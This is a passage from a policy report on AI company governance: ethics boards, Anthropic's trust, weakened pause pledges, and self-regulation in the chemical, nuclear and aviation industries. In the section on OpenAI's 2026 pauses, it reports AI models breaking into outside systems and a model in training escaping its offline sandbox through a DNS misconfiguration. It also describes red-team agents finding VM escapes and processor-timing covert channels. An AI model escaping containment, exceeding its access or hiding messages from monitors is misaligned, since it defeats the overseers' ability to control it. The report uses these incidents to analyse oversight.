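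That is only their side of the dispute. But even if OpenAI had good reasons, employees who don't know where the limits are will tend to say less. A committee could help by giving staff a confidential way to reach it and reviewing the dismissal of anyone who has raised a safety concern.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a less direct power, the right to elect some of the company's directors. The trust's special Class T shares at first let it elect one of five directors and would later let it elect three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says the directors they elected became a majority in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

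Anthropic's trust can't halt a model or dismiss an employee. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive directly, even once it had elected most of the board, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised Anthropic on the design, thought a crisis like OpenAI's could still happen there.

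Indirect control has some advantages, since directors learn more about the business than trustees do and can respond to a problem without a public fight. But influence through elections is slow, and a decision about a dangerous model may take only a few days. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both have run or helped to run large organisations, but neither is an AI safety researcher.

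The trust also lacks final authority over the company. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Under the proposed structure, its seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including elections for the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust does more to protect Anthropic's mission from outside investors than to protect the public from the founders.

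The trust had four trustees in July 2026, with a fifth to come, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They included Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Neil Buddy Shah, a global health leader. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This criticism is fair if the trustees are supposed to judge models, but less so if their job is to choose directors who can.

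The trust and its directors are not publicly known to have stopped any release that Anthropic's management wanted. They may have agreed with management so far, since Anthropic's managers have restricted models themselves.

### Known vetoes and overrulings

| Body | What it decided or advised | What happened | Who could overrule it | What the public saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ATEAC, 2019 | Nothing | Google closed it after nine days | Google | The members' names and the closure |
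| Axon's board, 2019 | No facial recognition on body cameras | Axon agreed | Axon's management | A full report |
| Axon's board, 2022 | No police trial of Taser drones | Axon announced drones for schools, then paused the project | Axon's management | The resignations and the members' reasons |
| Meta's Oversight Board, 2021 | Trump's suspension needed an end date | Facebook set a term of two years | Nobody, on single cases; Meta, on wider policy | The full ruling |
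| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Dismissal of Altman | Altman returned within five days | Nobody in law; staff and investors in practice | A short statement, then press reports |
| OpenAI's safety committee, by May 2026 | Two formal requests for delay | Kolter testified that nobody resisted | Apparently the nonprofit's board, by changing the committee's powers | The number of requests, through a lawsuit |
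| Anthropic's trust, by late 2026 | No known veto | It elected a majority of directors | Founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz | Appointments and share rules |

The clearest successes were narrow ones, in which Axon's board and Meta's Oversight Board each gave a definite answer to a single question and published its reasons. The record is too small and uneven to yield a success rate. Companies announce new boards but seldom publish the advice they reject. Outside members can resign publicly, while a staff committee whose advice is always rejected may leave no public record. The two delays at OpenAI became known only because Elon Musk sued the company.

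### Publicity or prevention?

Critics accuse many companies of ethics washing, which means advertising a commitment to ethics without acting on it. Scholars disagree about whether the term requires an intent to mislead. A definition based on behaviour is more useful here, because outsiders can sometimes observe what a company does but can rarely prove why. Under that definition, even a sincere and hard-working board can serve as ethics washing if the company doesn't change any products as a result of its work.

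One way to test whether an ethics board has power is to ask what would happen if it disappeared. According to a 1970s theory of organisations, a department has power when it deals with uncertainty that others face, is hard to replace, and does work that others can't proceed without. ATEAC soon disappeared without delaying any products. OpenAI's committee should pass the test because the company needs its approval, but a powerful board may still have too few staff or give way whenever a deadline is close.

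*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into products. These workers struggled to get attention when colleagues were preparing for a launch, and the value of their work was hard to express in the metrics companies use to judge performance. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. People who raised problems took a personal risk. A board with authority over launch dates could help these workers, but an advisory council that meets four times a year probably couldn't.

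Defenders of boards reply that a good one rarely needs its veto. Suppose two companies each plan ten risky launches. At the first, employees expect the board to refuse risky products, so they fix nine before it meets, and the board blocks the tenth. At the second, nobody fixes anything, and the board approves nine products and blocks one. Both boards have a record of one veto, but the first prevented ten times as much harm if the launches were equally dangerous.

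This is a good argument against judging boards by their vetoes alone. Kolter's account of delays caused by requests for data suggests that boards do prevent some problems this way. But a company can use the same argument to defend a board that does nothing. To tell an effective board from an ineffective one, someone would have to compare each plan before and after the board reviewed it, and know which plans staff had dropped because they expected a refusal. Much of this information is confidential for good reasons, but an auditor could examine it and publish the totals.

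### Comparable bodies with the law behind them

Research ethics committees review studies on human subjects, and US law gives them the power to reject those studies. For research under the main federal rules, a committee must have at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. The institution's managers may not approve a study the committee has rejected, whereas Google's managers could have ignored ATEAC, the company's external advisory council on AI ethics.

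As with AI ethics boards, the effects of research ethics committees are hard to measure, and there is little evidence on how well they work. In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American committees. The studies showed a good deal about how committees operate and how much their decisions vary, but little about whether they protect participants.

The evidence from audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts, is more encouraging. Since 2002, American law has required listed companies to have audit committees made up of independent directors. These committees can hire their own advisers at the company's expense and must have a procedure for complaints from employees.

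Abbott, Parker and Peters compared 88 companies that had to correct their published accounts in the 1990s with similar companies that didn't. Companies whose audit committees were independent, met often and included a financial expert were less likely to have needed corrections. Companies that were already careful may also have been more likely to set up such committees, so the committees may not explain all of the difference.

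Researchers could do that study because corrected accounts are public and easy to count. AI companies have no equivalent record yet, although the incident reports that states now require could become one. But there are at most a dozen frontier developers, so it will be hard to separate a board's influence from other differences between companies.

The comparison still suggests that an AI company's board should have an approval right, independence from the company, its own staff and access to information. OpenAI's committee already has an approval right and a chair from outside the company's board, but it seems to lack its own staff, and a majority of the nonprofit's directors also serve the company. The same questions about staff, independence and information apply to the board committees that six developers promised in the White House Accord.

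Even a well-designed board answers to the company or its owners, so it can't decide on the public's behalf how much risk is acceptable. It may contribute most to public oversight by giving officials warnings they would otherwise never hear. The reporting duty that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed for internal inspectors could ensure that it does. If an AI company's safety committee asked for a delay because of a grave risk and the company decided to release the model anyway, the committee would have to notify a regulator, ideally before the launch.

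## Do voluntary safety promises hold when they become costly?

An internal board can hold a company to its safety rules only while those rules remain in place, and most of them are voluntary promises that the company can rewrite. Such promises are easy to keep when they require little sacrifice, so the most useful evidence comes from cases in which a company stood to lose money or fall behind a rival.

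### Two scorecards

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can do, study harms to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

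The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators covering security practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

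The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple scored lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company that published nothing scored zero, even if it was keeping the promise in private. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences, and some of the signatories hardly develop models of their own, so the 17% score for security is weak evidence that companies protected their weights badly. Half the companies also scored zero on the promise to reward people for reporting flaws, but those rewards only work if people know about them, so the silence there probably does mean the companies did nothing.

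All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave real power to their trust and safety teams, which deal with harmful uses of a product. This fits the idea that companies keep the easiest promises first. But Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the pledge had changed anything, because companies got full credit even for things they would have done anyway.

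The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct and assesses the quality of companies' safety work as well as whether there is evidence of it. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. For the summer edition, its staff gathered evidence available up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators. The evidence came from published material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades.

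| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Plans for controlling far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

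The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute had to take the companies' official reports as true. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These are only two of 37 indicators, so they can't explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but the rough order of the companies is more reliable than the exact grades.

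The Index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost".

### How the pledges to pause changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready.

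In May 2025, shortly before applying a security standard to a model for the first time, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated employees. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the biological danger at that level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. This reasoning may well be right, but the timing made it look as if the company had lowered the standard to meet it.

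A much larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic (2026) explained that test results were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards that the old policy would eventually have required were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of protection against theft "currently not possible".

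Anthropic could have kept the old promise on paper by making the higher safeguards easy to meet. It deserves some credit for refusing to do that and for saying openly what it was giving up.

The deeper reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Askell and colleagues describe the same race. Yet Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that this had not yet happened, and it gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would become too great a disadvantage.

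The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace the company's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic will delay until its own are as good.

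Anthropic's commitment that depends on having a lead lapses when a rival catches up, which is when waiting would start to hurt the company. The other commitment requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, including secretive ones, and no longer applies if even one company is careless. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The definition of "highly capable" may soon matter, since METR's study of Anthropic suggested that AI was already advancing about twice as fast as before.

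Some people had relied on the old promise. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. People may take a job, or decide that a law isn't urgent, because of a promise like that. In place of the old limits, the new policy offers more disclosure: regular risk reports, outside reviews of some of them, and public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on. These measures help outsiders see a danger but don't oblige anyone to stop.

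Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, the company would stop developing a model if its risk was still Critical after safeguards. The version described in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, both during development and before release. OpenAI also moved mass persuasion from the framework to other policies. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that any adjustment didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and would announce it publicly, among other conditions.

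In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind mentioned pausing development or deployment if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready. In February 2025 the company added that its use of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Later versions cover more dangers, including manipulation and risks from models used inside the company. But the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which internal body could halt a release without top executives' agreement.

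A careful company can lose influence by stopping alone. But if several companies reserve the right to weaken their safeguards when a rival does, one reckless release could weaken safeguards at all of them. Such promises also require a body that can tell whether competitors are complying, and none exists.

### Promises about resources and customers

OpenAI's most famous broken promise, made in July 2023, was to give 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years, to a new team that would work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it anything close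 to 20%.

The promise was vague, and outsiders could not easily check it because OpenAI never published how much computing power it had secured or how much the team got each quarter. They learned of the problem only when people left.

OpenAI also announced a Preparedness team in 2023 to track catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right without a published list of the team's staff and duties.

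Military work offers evidence on both sides. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept two limits, on autonomous weapons and on domestic surveillance. When the Pentagon, a customer with a great deal of power over Anthropic, demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, the company kept its promise and forfeited the contract.

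### OpenAI pauses its training twice

OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work in August 2026 and again in September. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company halted research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and restarted them one at a time. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and much of the work on Astra was waiting for more secure systems.

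The August pause had two causes, the break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development. So the pause was at least partly a case of a company keeping a voluntary promise when doing so was expensive.

During the pause, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the new system reads a model's written reasoning. Jakub Pachocki said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

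Anthropic did not follow. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But its own models had recently broken into other organisations' systems.

On 20 September a model in training escaped from OpenAI's offline copy of the web. It reached an outside chatbot by exploiting a mistake in the settings of the system that translates web names into addresses. OpenAI paused frontier training until 1 October and had teams of its own agents attack its research systems.

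Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) that none of the routes was easy to use without alerting its monitors. But the agents also found unknown software flaws and ways to break out of virtual machines, and they could pass each other messages by changing how quickly a processor loaded data. OpenAI fixed many of these faults and reported others to the suppliers, so the eleven days did improve security.

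OpenAI hasn't said how much the pauses cost. They were long enough to matter to a company preparing to sell shares, though GPT-6.1 Astra still came out on 3 September. As with Astra, the summer's accidents had given OpenAI unusually strong reasons to be careful. OpenAI alone decided when each pause was over. It says that frontier training will stay offline until better safeguards justify more access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it hasn't explained what those safeguards would be.

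In one case OpenAI has done more than it promised. On 29 September, during the second pause, it published reinforcement learning guidelines that called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By mid-November it listed safety cases among the processes it was already using. A company can do better or worse than its written policy, which is another reason to judge it by its actions.

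### What can hold one company to its word

Some laws that weren't written for AI can still make a promise costly to break. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. It has to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. In 2024 the FTC took action against DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

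In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena doesn't mean a company has broken the law. The FTC answers to an administration that had been in a dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders may find it hard to tell enforcement from political pressure.

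Deception law works best on statements about the present. If a company falsely says that it monitors all its training runs, investigators can compare the claim with the records. A promise to pause in future is much harder to enforce, especially when the company reserves the right to change its policy and announces the change openly, as Anthropic did. Enforcement is also harder because few customers choose a chatbot for its developer's promise to pause.

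The FTC often obtains an order instead of a large fine for a company's first deception, but breaking the order can be very expensive. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating an earlier privacy order. These orders commonly last 20 years. A settlement that required an AI developer to keep the safeguards it had advertised would turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty.

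Product liability law lets people sue over harm from a badly designed product. Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged relatives to harm themselves. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead, partly on the basis that its app was a product. A company's safety promises could matter in such a case. If the company described a safeguard and later removed it, a lawyer can argue that it knew about the danger and how to reduce it.

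But liability applies only after the harm, and the victim must prove that the model caused it. A company whose database was altered by an AI agent can prove this more easily than the victims of a biological attack whose planners used a chatbot along with many other sources.

Employees are usually the first to know when a company breaks a promise. In 2024, press reports revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company then dropped those terms. Anthropic now promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Its employees can report violations of its scaling policy anonymously and choose among several recipients, and the board gets an update every quarter. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but found that the company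 had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and breaking a voluntary promise usually isn't illegal, so an engineer who reveals that a safety team never got its promised computing power may have no protection. California's SB 53 narrows this gap by protecting certain staff who report a catastrophic danger. The share offerings planned by OpenAI and Anthropic may narrow it further, because misleading investors is illegal and federal law protects employees of listed companies who report it.

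A large customer can also write a safety promise into a contract. A bank might insist that the developer report serious incidents within a day, or reserve the right to end the contract if the developer weakens its safety framework. Such terms need no regulator, but customers bargain mainly for their own safety, and a bank has little reason to pay for protection against a biological attack. Some customers want fewer limits, as the Pentagon did.

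Two companies that both want to launch a product quickly are not well placed to hold each other back. In its 2023 progress report on the White House promises, OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft that had to approve either company's release of a sufficiently capable model. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

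### Promising together

If no company will slow down alone, several could agree to slow down together. In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei was among the signatories. There were soon more than 1,200 of them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

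Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's own statement, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

These calls have drawn attention to the problem but have so far committed nobody to anything. Shortly before the statement, the Future of Life Institute observed that the companies' earlier calls for a possible pause applied only if developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The companies hadn't said what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety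 laws urged the developers to stop waiting and immediately agree on a pacing framework among themselves.

Antitrust law makes it harder for developers to agree to delay their next models. US law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint delay would leave customers with fewer products to choose from, whatever the developers' motives. A court might weigh the benefits of the agreement against the harm to competition, but it could refuse to count safety as a benefit.

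The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, because antitrust law doesn't accept the argument that competition is itself harmful. AI developers who defended an agreement to stop racing by saying that racing was dangerous would be making much the same argument. Losing such a case can mean paying three times the damages, and executives who take part in the worst kinds of agreement can go to prison. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against even an agreement that a court would probably allow.

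Many forms of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Companies can share information about security flaws, develop common tests, and pause independently. Courts also protect joint lobbying of the government, which may be one reason the July statement was addressed to Washington. An agreement not to release a model until it passes a particular safety test would probably be easier to defend than an agreement to release nothing for six months, because any company could launch as soon as its model passed.

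Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors doesn't require an agreement, since each company could publish its own conditions and respond to what the others do. But regulators can object even without an agreement. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a newspaper coupon publisher, after its chief executive used a call with investors to signal that it would stop cutting prices if its rival did the same. A statement about safety measures is much easier to justify than one about prices, but a conditional promise to delay a product could still worry a regulator.

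The Justice Department will review a proposed agreement on request and say whether it intends to challenge it. A favourable answer wouldn't bind Chinese developers or settle when a pause should begin. But to get that answer, the companies would have to write down what they propose to do.

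## What happened when other hazardous industries policed themselves?

Most AI safety promises date from 2023 or later, so it is too early to know how they will hold up over decades. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear power companies, aircraft makers and stockbrokers have policed themselves for much longer, and the results have varied widely.

### Chemicals: codes without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

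The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each company chose how much and how, and using less office paper could count. Members graded their own progress every year and sent the results to the association. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did in the programme's first decade.

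In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether an industry could regulate itself without penalties. American law had required factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals since 1987, and King and Lenox used the reports of 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, up to 1996. To account for differences in harm, they gave more weight to chemicals for which a smaller spill legally requires an emergency response. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated the normal emissions for a plant of each size in each branch of the industry, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

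Members of Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than similar companies outside it. They also improved more slowly after 1990, when non-members sped up and members continued at about their old pace. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at the total would have thought the programme was a success.

When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the members' lag was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could detect only a large effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that membership sped up improvement, but only weak evidence that membership slowed it.

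Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same. Estimates for the same years suggest that members' plants emitted about 16% more pollution than comparable plants.

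Companies made better use of the programme's lessons on accidents than of its lessons on pollution, perhaps because an explosion wrecks their own equipment and injures their own workers, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A voluntary AI programme might well show the same pattern.

From 2005, the association required every member to hire an independent auditor and renew its certificate every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' and non-members' emissions at 821 plants before and after the change, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

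An earlier draft of the emissions study, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), suggests two reasons. The auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, and it could pass without reaching any particular level of emissions. Certification also had less to add by 2002, because laws and regulations then covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

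Responsible Care did help the companies. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how an accident at one chemical company affected the share prices of others with plants in the same branch of the industry. Those shares fell by about 0.3% on average before Bhopal, about 1.1% after it, and a negligible amount once Responsible Care existed. Regulators seem to have been reassured too. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members' plants got fewer planned government inspections, and possibly more lenient ones.

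The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) reports that members' injury and illness rate has fallen by more than 26% since 2017 and is about a third of the rate for the whole chemical industry. The improvement may be real, but these figures can't separate the effect of Responsible Care from differences between the companies that join and those that don't.

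### Nuclear power: inspectors from other companies

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. That December, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and raise their standards. According to the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, the companies committed to this effort because they recognized that one company's actions affect all the others. The main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this idea.

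Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than a plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must also help pay. The blogger Devanney calls this arrangement a "suicide pact".

INPO's main tool is peer review. Around 2010, a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors and the rest were on loan from the industry. They spent two weeks at the plant, watching how people ran it and handled simulated emergencies, and INPO then graded the plant from 1 to 5. Once a year, INPO's president privately showed all the grades to the companies' chief executives, and any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot.

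The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, could also look at the grades, and it charged less for plants with the best ones. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none ever tried.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's self-regulatory body, can't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. In the mid-1980s INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, which kept pressing, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel that INPO had convened later condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

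American reactors now have far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits INPO, the companies' own safety culture, a strong regulator, and rules that focus on the biggest risks. INPO's Jeff Place told Gallier that the companies' own teams deserve most of the credit (*Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, 2026). Every American operator belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals. Peach Bottom is better evidence of INPO's influence than the general trend, because INPO plainly helped to change what a company did there.

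Peer reviewers can also miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor vessel's lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it in time. INPO also keeps its grades from the public. The secrecy probably makes companies more open with inspectors, but outsiders have to trust that the NRC will act on what it learns.

### Aviation: employees who work for the regulator

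The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of airliner, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do part of this work. An engineer paid by Boeing can approve technical data on the FAA's behalf. Congress requires the FAA to delegate this work, mainly because manufacturers employ far more specialists than the government could.

Flying became much safer under this practice. Between 1955 and 1991, the number of airline flights grew at least tenfold, while major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year to four or five. The chance of a major accident on any one flight therefore fell by at least 96%. Better engines, navigation and training account for much of this improvement, but delegation evidently didn't prevent it.

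Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had given the plane larger engines, which changed how it handled, and had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down to compensate. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and in both crashes a false reading made it push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. According to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*, several Boeing engineers and test pilots had raised concerns about MCAS, but nobody fixed the problems. The FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according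 to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Good Morning America reported the committee's finding that Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety, which spared it closer FAA scrutiny. It also quoted the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, complaining that the plane, which met the existing standards, was "compliant and not safe".

The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote that report, and others disputed its view of delegation. FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* describes a separate review that found the process effective. Sam Graves, the committee's leading Republican, argued that this finding disproved the claim that the whole system needed rebuilding. The FAA replied to the committee that its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks'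 *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

Delegation had worked for decades, and the FAA could hardly have replaced all of Boeing's engineers with its own. But Boeing controlled the information the FAA used to decide where to look hardest. AI developers have similar control when they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level, because that decision determines which tests and safeguards follow. A regulator could make that decision itself and still let the company run the tests.

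Congress kept delegation but tightened it with a 2020 law that lets the FAA approve or reject the individual employees who act for it and bars their supervisors from interfering with that work. In 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, the opportunities for retaliation against these employees.

### Finance: a private body with legal powers

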